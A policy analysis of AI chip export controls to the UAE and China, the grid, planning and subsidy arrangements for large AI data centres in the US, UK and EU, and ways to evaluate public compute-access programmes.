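The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. A company that wants to join can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and the commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. The regulations allow 90 days for an ordinary licence. An unlisted company should also check how the November 2026 rule affects it, because that rule removed a worldwide provision on which BIS had based part of the UAE requirement.

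MGX's advantage is weaker than it looks because the promise of favourable review appears in the rule's introduction, not its legal text, so every MGX shipment still needs its own approval. The advantage has also attracted political attention. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. Just Security adds that before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. The order of events doesn't prove that the approvals were given in exchange for the purchase, but a buyer whose permission looks like a favour has reason to worry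 that the next administration might withdraw it.

Just Security found few visible gains for the United States. The UAE made no apparent new security commitments and offered no public concessions on its relations with China or Russia. Its main reported promise was that G42 would become a US company, mostly owned by American investors.

#### What the April 2027 deadline does

G42 and Core42 received 270 days of access, and about four months remain as of early December 2026. The deadline lets Washington enforce the ownership promise after it has stopped reviewing individual shipments. In September, G42 was in early talks about selling a majority stake to an American company or setting up a new entity in the United States, but had made no final decision, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

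The deadline weakens G42 in its talks with investors. An American company that knows G42 needs a majority owner by April can wait, then ask for a lower price or more control. G42 can protect itself by negotiating with several investors at once, or by pursuing the new entity, which might let its current owners keep more influence.

G42's bargaining position with Washington improves with each delivery. If the permission ended, G42 could not import more chips but would keep those already in Abu Dhabi, so it has a strong reason to bring in as many as it can before April. An order placed in March for delivery in June would arrive too late, and in a shortage the supplier may not be able to deliver sooner. Washington would still control G42's access to later generations of chips and to replacements for those that fail.

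US officials could also let G42's permission lapse without stopping the eight American companies from building in the UAE, because those companies keep their own permissions. But refusing to renew it would anger a government that supported the United States in a war and discourage other countries from making similar promises.

Neither side knows exactly what G42 has to do because, as Morgan Lewis notes, the rule does not define "become U.S. companies". Officials could accept a new American holding company with the same people in charge, or insist on majority American ownership and an American board. This lets them reward or punish G42 for matters unrelated to ownership, so G42 should ask for written criteria before it sells any shares. If it can't finish a sale in time, it can apply to stay on the list, but it would have to apply by about 1 March because the decision takes 30 days and notification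 can take up to five more.

### China: a sale that needs two governments

Gulf governments wanted the chips, but the Chinese government worries about depending on them. To sell in China, Nvidia has had to satisfy both that government and the US government, which worries about letting China buy them.

In April 2025 the White House blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The ban led to $4.5 billion in charges for the company. According to Nvidia's own account, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and other policymakers in July and stressed the company's support for American jobs and manufacturing. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* reports that the administration assured Nvidia and AMD that it would allow sales again. Trade talks were also under way, and Fortune (2025) had reported in June that the controls might loosen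 in exchange for Chinese rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Huang's lobbying may therefore have succeeded partly because resuming sales could also serve as a concession in the trade talks.

In return for permitting the resumed sales, the US government wanted 15% of the revenue from them, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero*. China's competition authority opened an investigation into Nvidia at about the same time. By October, Huang was saying the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025)).

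In December 2025 Trump then announced that Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a larger payment to the United States, 25% of the proceeds. In January BIS introduced the case-by-case licences and the supply and security conditions described earlier. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that Trump called the payment a tariff. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect the payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charged it when the chips entered the country.

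In March 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting H200 production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible.

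Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that these had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. At the server power figure used earlier for H100s, 100,000 chips would draw almost 130 megawatts before cooling.

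These terms let China's largest technology companies buy some Nvidia chips while preserving a market for Chinese ones. Beijing could loosen the terms if domestic chips proved inadequate, or tighten them in a trade dispute. The terms made Washington's permission much less valuable to Nvidia and greatly reduced the value of Washington's 25% share.

Nvidia's chip sales in China picked up briefly. In late August the company was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), but it went on to sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter. A 25% payment on that amount would be $600 million.

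#### The position in December 2026

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped sending H200s and related chips to China and had left such sales out of its forecast, although Washington had approved them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had filed its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

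Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November and soon defended licensed sales again. He argues that restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Nvidia could therefore reverse its decision, but Congress has become more hostile. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. A Chinese developer planning a cluster for 2027 should not count on H200s from Nvidia.

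### First call for American buyers

When chips are scarce, a domestic buyer might have wanted any chip that is sold abroad. This was the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, which the US Senate added to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. To get a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another country under an arms embargo, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first.

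Nvidia opposed the proposal, saying that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of chips and that the proposal would restrict competition. Microsoft publicly supported it, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. Both are among the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips and would have moved up the queue. Anthropic, which rents chips from such companies and competes with Chinese developers, also supported it. The White House lobbied against the proposal, and congressional leaders left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025, the same month Trump announced the H200 sales.

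The idea has survived in weaker forms, such as the supply conditions in the January 2026 licence policy for China. BIS also says the UAE's access comes "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", though the UAE rule sets no limit on the number of chips. An administration can change such conditions or apply them loosely, whereas a law would have bound it.

Nvidia now accepts the general principle that America should have priority. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* to the Senate committee, Huang (2026) said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This commits the company to very little, since Huang did not say who would check that it happens, or what Nvidia would do when American and foreign customers want the same delivery date.

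A right of first refusal for Americans would mostly help companies that can pay for thousands of chips at short notice. A university or start-up would gain little unless the law also reserved chips for small orders. Nvidia forecasts no licensed sales of these chips to China, so a bill that covered only arms-embargoed countries would currently free up almost no supply. Applying the right to Gulf sales would affect more chips but would break the promise Washington has just made to the UAE.

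### Who has the stronger bargaining position

The Gulf's main strengths are money, cheap energy and fast construction. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States, according to Just Security. The war has eroded this advantage. Iranian missiles and drones have hit data centres in the region, and Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE, offline since March, were still down when Just Security published its analysis in August. Its model puts returns in the UAE below those in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs outside computing equipment, and annual war insurance of 0.5% of capital spending. Just Security considers these assumptions relatively conservative.

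Gulf governments also hope that hosting American technology companies will give Washington a reason to defend them, an idea that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations described to Semafor as "the mother of all insurance policies". A buyer that wants protection as well as chips is less able to walk away from a deal. So far this has brought them little protection, since the data centres became targets.

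The UAE can also invest in AI elsewhere. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French developer Mistral. This gives Abu Dhabi a stake in AI that doesn't depend entirely on the American or Chinese industry, though the data centre would still rely on US suppliers if it used Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's strength is its access to politicians. Huang's lobbying preceded two policy reversals, in July and December 2025, and the defeat of the GAIN AI Act. But lobbying in Washington could not make Beijing accept the chips, and Nvidia's closeness to the administration has become a liability in Congress. Other companies lobby against Nvidia. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China at all. Both companies have a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic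 gains if its Chinese rivals have less compute.

The licensing state has the strongest position because it can stop future supplies without the buyer's consent, but it weakens that position if it acts erratically. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US went from banning sales of the H20 to China, to allowing them in return for a payment, to allowing sales of a better chip for a larger payment. A buyer that expects the terms to change again will pay less for American chips, stockpile them while it can, and spend more on alternatives. The UAE has the same reason for caution, since BIS created its exemption by rule and could remove it the same way.

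A company whose chip purchase depends on a government's permission should account in its contracts for the risk of losing that permission. It can ask the supplier to refund deposits if the permission ends before delivery, and negotiate a right to delay payments for a building that has no chips. It should also plan for spare parts, since a cluster is harder to maintain if its owner can't import replacements.

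### Supervised access or security for sale

Supporters of the Gulf deals see them as a way to spread American technology under American supervision. The Middle East Institute argues that secure data centres in the region could serve customers in Asia and Africa, add to the computing power on the American side, and draw other countries away from Chinese suppliers. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also presents the deals as a chance to align the Gulf's technology with American goals, despite the risks. Events in 2023 support part of this case, because Chinese companies moved in when Washington refused.

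The argument is strongest for the November 2025 approvals, which covered limited quantities of chips and carried conditions. It is much harder to apply to G42's position since July 2026. According to Just Security, the company can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that applied to its earlier shipments. The magazine also warned that limits on remote use by Chinese companies had ended with the licences that contained them. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called such commentary inaccurate and says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

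Some supervision remains. The law firm Covington explains that companies on the UAE list still need a licence for chips destined for users headquartered in China, or for training models that would serve Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. The November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies also closes much of the gap that Just Security identified. But the US government can no longer routinely inspect G42's security plans before each large shipment, or refuse the shipment if the plans are poor.

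The China payments are more plainly an exchange of security for revenue. A 25% charge raises the price of a chip but doesn't control how the buyer uses it. Officials added separate conditions for that, which would work equally well without the payment. Even $600 million every quarter would be less than 0.05% of annual federal spending, too little to justify a sale that poses a serious military risk. If officials think the risk is low enough to permit the sale, the payment is extra revenue, but it also gives them a reason to keep judging the risk low.

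Investment pledges may not bring in new money. The UAE already had over $1 trillion invested in the United States, and it may have invested some of what it promised for chips anyway. Officials would get more by asking for a named project with a completion date, and by releasing chips in stages as the buyer meets security conditions that an inspector can check. The November 2025 approvals came close to that model. Publishing their terms would have let Congress judge whether the buyers had met them, and let other countries see what they would have to offer.

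## Securing land, electricity and public co-funding for data centres

A company that has bought its chips and obtained any export licence it needs still has to find a building with enough electricity to run them, which can take longer than getting the chips. The owner of 100,000 idle GPUs would lose about £6 million a day in rental income at the illustrative £2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier. Planners, utilities and grid operators all have to agree before the power comes on. Approval from one doesn't bind the others, so a developer usually negotiates with several at once.

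### The power that 100,000 chips need

The calculation is short:

Power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × (1 + share added by cooling and losses)

At 2 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips and their servers draw 200 megawatts. If cooling and electrical losses add 20%, the site needs 240 megawatts.

Two kilowatts per chip is reasonable for current systems. The Middle East Institute's estimate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt gives the same figure, but if that gigawatt already includes cooling, the site would need only 200 megawatts. Older chips use less power. The H100 servers described earlier use about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 H100s would need about 153 megawatts with the same overhead.

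Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. An overhead of 20% is a PUE of 1.2. In HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), the British government asks for a PUE of 1.3 or lower at new sites, which would allow this site to use up to 260 megawatts. The government also estimates that the UK will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, equivalent to 25 sites of 240 megawatts.

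### Seven steps from a site to a connection

| Step | Who decides | What the developer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Landowner and developer | Land near a high-voltage line, with room to expand |
| Planning and environmental permits | Local or national planning authority, and courts if opponents sue | Water, noise, air quality and effects on neighbours |
| Grid application | Utility or network company | Peak demand, start date and evidence that the project is real |
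| Network study | Grid operator, often with the utility | Whether existing lines and power stations can serve the site |
| Deposit | Grid operator or utility, under a regulator's rules | How much money the developer loses if it withdraws |
| Upgrades | Utility, with its regulator | Which lines and substations the site needs, and who pays |
| Connection | Utility and grid operator | Whether the site's equipment behaves safely during faults |

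Developers can save a lot of time by overlapping some of these steps. A few very large English projects use a national planning route that should take around 18 months, and network studies in part of the United States take two years. With those timelines, a developer that waited for planning approval before starting the network study would need about three and a half years, compared with two years if it started both together. However, a developer that starts both together may lose its deposit if planners refuse the site.

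Deposits exist because developers often apply for power at several sites and build at only one. Each speculative application makes the grid operator plan for demand that may never arrive, and delays the projects behind it in the queue. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) compares the policies governments use to speed up connections and finds that requiring proof of a project's maturity is simple to mandate and easy for developers to comply with. A developer can prepare this proof early by securing land rights and financing and drawing up a realistic construction schedule.

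### The United States: federal rules and state prices

The federal government regulates long-distance transmission, while states regulate most siting decisions and what utilities charge, so federal help with permits solves only part of the problem. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to make federal land available. The same month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

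A developer that uses a federal site does not have to search for land, but it still needs a power station or a utility with spare electricity. Many projects on private land need no major federal permit, so faster federal reviews help them little.

#### Connecting very large users

Most of the debate in Washington is about access to the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider common rules for connecting "large loads", which FERC describes as users of more than about 20 megawatts. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules or change them. FERC's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* (2026) lists five areas for reform, including faster studies, clearer costs and new services for users who can reduce their demand.

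FERC did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Its orders also leave out utilities outside the six regions (Linklaters, *FERC orders data center integration reforms*). But one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

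The order with the most at stake went to PJM, which runs the largest US grid, in and around the Mid-Atlantic. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 gigawatts, or the equivalent of 125 sites of 240 megawatts each.

In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggests a higher threshold than the energy secretary's, covering new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site. At 2.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, this is about 21,000 chips. A developer could avoid the threshold by spreading 100,000 chips over five distant sites of 48 megawatts each, but using them all for one training run would then be much harder.

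Under FERC's order, the customer that applies for transmission service is often the local utility, acting on the data centre's behalf, so the developer depends on how well the utility presents its case. FERC also told PJM to protect existing agreements and allow time to finish those that are nearly complete, which gives a developer with good terms a reason to sign soon.

#### PJM's two plans

PJM's independent market monitor wanted to delay connecting large users until there were enough power stations and lines to serve them. FERC denied its complaint, according to RTO Insider. PJM's board preferred to let large users connect if they brought their own generating capacity or agreed to cut their demand when PJM asked.

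On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of that plan too. The commission thought the rules for cutting off users that lacked matching generation intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A developer that had arranged a new power station to satisfy the plan could no longer assume this would speed up its connection.

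FERC gave grid operators until 17 August to answer its June orders, but they could ask for up to 90 more days if they intended to propose reforms (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). PJM filed a new plan on 16 November. Under the plan, PJM would study power stations and large users together, cut the study time from two years to one, and require money and proof of readiness earlier (PJM, 2026). PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. As of early December, a developer in the region should therefore still plan for a two-year study.

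Some companies that the plan should help are against it. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that it would slow connections for both power stations and customers (Miller, 2026). He has a point that a single large study is risky, because one big withdrawal could change the results for everyone else. BloombergNEF has found no evidence yet that Texas's version of a group study is helping. Even a successful plan would speed up only the study. PJM itself says that power stations and lines are not coming online quickly enough, and that study time is the part its planners can influence.

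#### Who pays if the data centre never fills up

State regulators increasingly make data centres pay for capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved such a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. Large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. After that period, a developer that reserved 240 megawatts would have to pay for at least 204, even if it used only 120. Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments, under 14-year contracts, for Dominion Energy's largest customers from January 2027.

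These tariffs discourage exaggerated requests and protect other customers if a project fails. They also favour companies that can promise more than a decade of payments, which many start-ups cannot. In October 2026 the Energy Department urged PJM to track which projects open, shrink or are dropped, to help charge the cost of new power stations to the customers responsible (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

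Contract terms can still cause disputes. According to Utility Dive (2026), Microsoft has complained that data-centre agreements in Wisconsin fail to protect other electricity customers. Another developer, PowerHouse Hillwood, accuses the utility ComEd of using its monopoly power to block the developer's planned data centre in Illinois. A site usually has only one local utility, so a developer should try to agree the main terms of service before it buys the land.

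### What Britain's AI Growth Zones grant

AI Growth Zones are areas where the British government gives data centres priority for power and planning. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out these measures in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer.

| Type of help | What the zone offers |
|---|---|
| Grid capacity | Priority for capacity that other projects give up, or capacity held at a particular connection point |
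| Private construction | Possible permission for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations |
| Electricity price | Up to £24 off each megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in North East England from April 2027 |
| Planning | Specialist advisers for councils, protected land and, in England, the option for ministers to take over a decision |
| Local benefits | Up to £5 million per zone at first for AI adoption; English councils keep all growth in business rates for 25 years |

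The government estimates that these measures could bring power up to five years sooner and save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year. Scaled to a 240-megawatt site, the saving would be up to £38 million a year in Scotland and about £22 million in the North East. The discount is larger in Scotland because wind farms there sometimes produce more electricity than the lines can carry south, and a nearby data centre can use some of the surplus. The discount still depends on legislation, and the government will review it in 2030, well within the life of a data centre.

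Andy Burnham's government has kept the five zones and added conditions for state help. Its Data Centre Covenant, published with the Budget on 28 October 2026, sets five tests: paying a fair share of energy costs, investing locally, meeting environmental standards, creating jobs and strengthening national security. All data centres are "encouraged" to meet them, but only "strategic" ones must do so to qualify for extra help. In return, ministers may reserve grid capacity for a site, transfer another project's connection contract to it or, in exceptional cases, allow temporary power generation on site.

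The government has not yet defined "strategic", as Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out. A developer could therefore promise a costly package of local benefits and then fail to qualify. Making those promises conditional on a connection date would be safer. National planning guidance is late too. Ministers promised in November 2025 to consult on it within three months, but the Covenant still lists a draft for consultation.

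### The EU's gigafactory call

The European Union plans to help AI gigafactories, industrial data centres with very large numbers of advanced AI chips, by becoming one of their customers. Regulation 2026/150 allowed EuroHPC to support them. The call for tenders opened on 30 July 2026 and closed on 12 November. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC will choose up to seven projects in early 2027. The bidders are consortia, or companies set up for the purpose, that bring together businesses, public bodies and investors.

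A promise to buy computing time helps the winners borrow, because lenders can see where some of the income will come from. EuroHPC JU expects this to attract more than €20 billion of private investment, or about €2.9 billion per site if seven winners share it equally.

EuroHPC JU says the EU and national contributions to each project will reflect the site's size and the range of "sovereign services" it provides, but its announcement gives no percentages and no weights for the selection criteria. The announcement also doesn't reserve a fixed share of capacity for the public. That share will depend on how much computing time EuroHPC JU and the participating countries buy. Before signing, a winning applicant should ask for a minimum purchase in GPU-hours and a price that doesn't fall automatically when newer chips arrive.

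The timetable carries two risks. Most of the public money comes from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, so a consortium has to borrow and build before much of it arrives. The sites are also supposed to open within 18 months of selection, or around autumn 2028, and a bidder whose site has no grid connection in progress is unlikely to meet that deadline.

### What developers offer in exchange

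#### Money for lines and substations

FERC wants a standard agreement that makes large customers bear the costs and risks of the upgrades they need, as Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) explains. Paying can be worthwhile for a developer in a hurry. Before running costs, a data centre earning £6 million a day in rental income would recover the cost of a £180 million line if the line let it connect a month sooner. Under the two models the UK is considering for private construction, the developer builds the line and then either hands it to the network company or owns and operates it. Most AI companies would probably prefer to hand it over, since running a high-voltage line is a separate business.

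#### Their own generation

A data centre next to a power station may need less power from the public grid. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer such sites several kinds of service, described in Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. For example, a 240-megawatt data centre that generated 200 megawatts on site could reserve only 40 from the grid. Foley's article of the same title notes that this could avoid expensive upgrades and long delays. But if the generator failed, the site would have to shut down most of its chips.

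Developers often choose gas to power their data centres. BloombergNEF estimates that if American developers built and ran every gas plant they have announced alongside data centres, the plants would emit 10% as much as the US power sector did in 2025. It also warns that plants meant to be temporary may keep running after the grid connection arrives, because they are already paid for. In Cardiff, the developer Curtis Hall has proposed a temporary gas plant of 49.9 megawatts, just below the size that requires the Welsh government's approval (DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant*). A plant that size would power about 21,000 chips.

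#### Lower demand at peak times

A grid may have enough capacity for a new site on all but a few days a year. Suppose the site needs 240 megawatts, but the grid can guarantee only 150 until a new line opens. The developer could connect at once if it agreed to switch off about 37,500 chips when the grid operator asked. Switching them off would stop any training run that uses every chip, so the developer should use those chips for smaller experiments and other work that can be delayed.

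Cuts in power use help only if the operator controls them. On 22 July 2026, after a routine fault, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts, equivalent to about 16 sites of 240 megawatts, suddenly switched from PJM's grid to their own generators. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history. PJM (2026) reports that it affected voltage and power flows across the eastern United States, and has proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected through such faults. Before ordering backup equipment, a developer should check that it can comply with these rules.

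#### Jobs

Job promises attract local support but are often weak. In September 2025 the British government said the North East zone would create 5,000 jobs, and later admitted that the estimate came from the developer. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that a minister put direct jobs at 1,600, of which 1,200 were in construction, leaving 400 permanent jobs across ten data centres. These findings come from a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, on which EuropeanPowell advised, but most of the figures come from official answers to information requests.

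Officials also scaled down the North East figure to estimate 3,400 jobs for the Lanarkshire zone in Scotland. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) still used that estimate in August 2026. Planners would learn more from separate figures for construction and permanent jobs, with a penalty if the developer misses them.

#### Computing time for public use

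The Covenant calls for data centres to give the health service and other public services secure access to compute, but sets no amount. If the developer reserved 2% of its 100,000 chips, the public would get about 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, more than twice what the UK offered in its 2026 open call. At £2.50 an hour, this would be worth about £44 million, slightly more than the largest electricity discount the site could receive in Scotland. Officials could reasonably ask for such a share in return for the discount, and providing it would cost the developer less than paying cash if some of its chips would otherwise be idle.

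### A project halted in California and one approved in England

Imperial County, in southern California, approved an AI data centre of nearly a million square feet without a full environmental review. On 9 September 2026 a judge ruled that the county should have required one, and halted the project. The county's approval did not secure a water supply either, and the developer is suing the local irrigation district for water from the Colorado River, according to Bot Mutiny.

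In North East England, ten large data centres received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government announced a Growth Zone there. The main site, near Blyth, had been meant for a battery factory and had an electricity supply. The £20 billion that the government said the zone could attract was the further investment needed to use that supply. EuropeanPowell concludes that the zone "renamed an existing project", since no more data centres were planned.

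A local authority supported both projects, so political support alone doesn't explain the different results. The English project had settled land, permission and power before ministers became involved. In California, skipping the full review gave opponents grounds to stop the project, although it had looked like a way to save time. A developer offered a similar shortcut should compare the months saved with the cost of having to stop after ordering equipment.

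### Objections from residents and ratepayers

#### Higher bills

Residents fear they will pay for lines and power stations that mainly serve data centres. The British government replies that new demand may lower everyone's bills by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more users. Either can happen. For example, a grid with fixed costs of £1 billion a year that sells 100 million megawatt-hours must charge £10 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. If data centres buy another 10 million megawatt-hours without needing new lines, the charge falls to £9.09. If they need new lines that cost £150 million a year and all users share that cost, it rises to £10.45.

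The government's argument is therefore strongest where the grid has spare capacity, as in parts of Scotland, and weakest where it is already full. Charging data centres for the grid upgrades they cause removes much of the problem, but only if the regulator can identify those upgrades and the company stays in business long enough to pay for them.

#### Emissions and gas

In Ireland, demand from data centres quickly overtook clean power, as their share of the country's electricity rose from about 15% around 2021 to 23% in 2025. Long queues for grid connections led to a temporary moratorium on new connections in the Dublin area, and operators responded by planning sites that ran on their own gas turbines (Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). The moratorium protected the electricity grid but moved part of the demand to the gas network. Including on-site gas in the moratorium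 would have prevented this shift, but it would also have delayed more projects.

Irish regulators are considering cheaper gas contracts for data centres that accept interruptions. Paul Murphy, an opposition member of parliament, expects operators to burn diesel when the gas stops, which would be worse for the climate. British campaigners fear the same result, because the Covenant allows some temporary generation on site. The government told Alexander that it expected data centres to use clean British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". Developers near Slough, Cardiff and elsewhere are already considering gas, so the outcome depends heavily on how strictly ministers apply that limit.

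#### Too little say

Spotlight on Corruption found that businesses made up 79% of the organisations at ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met only two community groups, both after they had decided to create zones in those groups' areas. The Covenant promises communities "a meaningful say" in how a developer spends money on local benefits, but not in whether the data centre should be there.

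Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, calls the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth". The Covenant sets no penalty for a data centre that fails the tests, though ministers can refuse to help one that needs a faster connection. The growth minister has since said building will continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure" (Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

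Other places are becoming less accommodating. Denmark has moved data centres to the back of its connection queue, and in October 2026 a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. Developers who consult residents before choosing a final design can still move a noisy generator or change a cooling system that uses too much water. These changes cost far more once the equipment has been ordered, and residents then have less reason to believe that anyone is listening to them.

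## Checking whether an access programme has worked

Governments grant computing time to get research, models and companies that would not otherwise exist. Officials can count awards immediately, but the results may take years to appear, and many programmes never track them. An auditor could apply six tests.

| Test | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of awarded time used | GPU-hours used ÷ GPU-hours awarded, project by project | Wasteful software scores well |
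| Time from request to access | Median days from application to the first real job | Leaves out teams that gave up |
| Results that would not have happened otherwise | Compare winners with similar teams that lost | Winners may simply be better, and losers may find other machines |
| Spread across institutions and regions | Share of hours, not just awards, that each group receives | One small award puts a whole region on the map |
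| Cost per GPU-hour | Full cost of the machine ÷ GPU-hours used, against the rental price of similar chips | Old chips do less in an hour, and large buyers pay less than list price |
| Dependence on donors | Share of hours that companies donate, and when each promise ends | A count of donors ignores how much each one gives |

Total usage can hide failures. Suppose a programme gives one team a million GPU-hours and nine others 10,000 each. If the first team uses all its time and the others never start, users have consumed 92% of the awarded hours, but nine of the ten teams have gained nothing.

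In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) recommends tracking the proportion of awards that reach first use, how long that takes, and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. The paper follows one award, a 25-seat AI workspace for a research group at an American university. University policy required a review even for free tools. The researcher asked for one, received an automatic ticket and had heard nothing more 18 days later. The provider could still count the workspace as awarded. One case can't show how common such delays are, but a programme that stops measuring at the award would miss them.

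### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A lottery gives officials a rare chance to measure the effect of an award. If UKRI drew lots among equally rated proposals in its 2026 open call, the winners and losers should have been similar on average before the award, so later differences between them are probably due to the compute or to chance. UKRI would need to follow the losers too, as the cloud pilot planned to do.

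The main difficulty is the small number of applicants in each round. Suppose 20 teams win computing time and 60 are turned down, and two years later half the successful teams but only 30% of the others have released a working model. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. Officials could combine results from several rounds to get a firmer answer.

### Cost per GPU-hour

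Cost is easier to estimate. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts government investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn, an older machine in Cambridge, at about £350 million by 2030. Isambard-AI can supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, or about 239 million over five years. If Dawn's output counts for nothing, the cost per hour depends on how busy Isambard-AI is:

| Share of Isambard-AI's hours used | Cost per GPU-hour |
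|---|---|
| 100% | £1.47 |
| 80% | £1.83 |
| 50% | £2.93 |

At the illustrative market price of £2.50, the public machine is cheaper if users fill at least 59% of its hours. Any electricity and staff costs not included in the £350 million would raise that figure. The public machine will also compare less favourably as its chips age, because a GPU-hour rented in 2030 will probably provide much more computing than one on a 2025 chip.

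### NAIRR's record

NAIRR does best on geographical spread. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, one of the pilot's non-profit partners, reports more than 250 research projects in 40 states after the first year. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 projects.

A count of states doesn't show which institutions receive the computing time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, accounted for about 71% of users of the shared national machines between 2014 and 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. That period ended just before the NAIRR pilot began, so the figures are a baseline. NSF could show whether NAIRR has spread access more widely by publishing the same shares for NAIRR awards.

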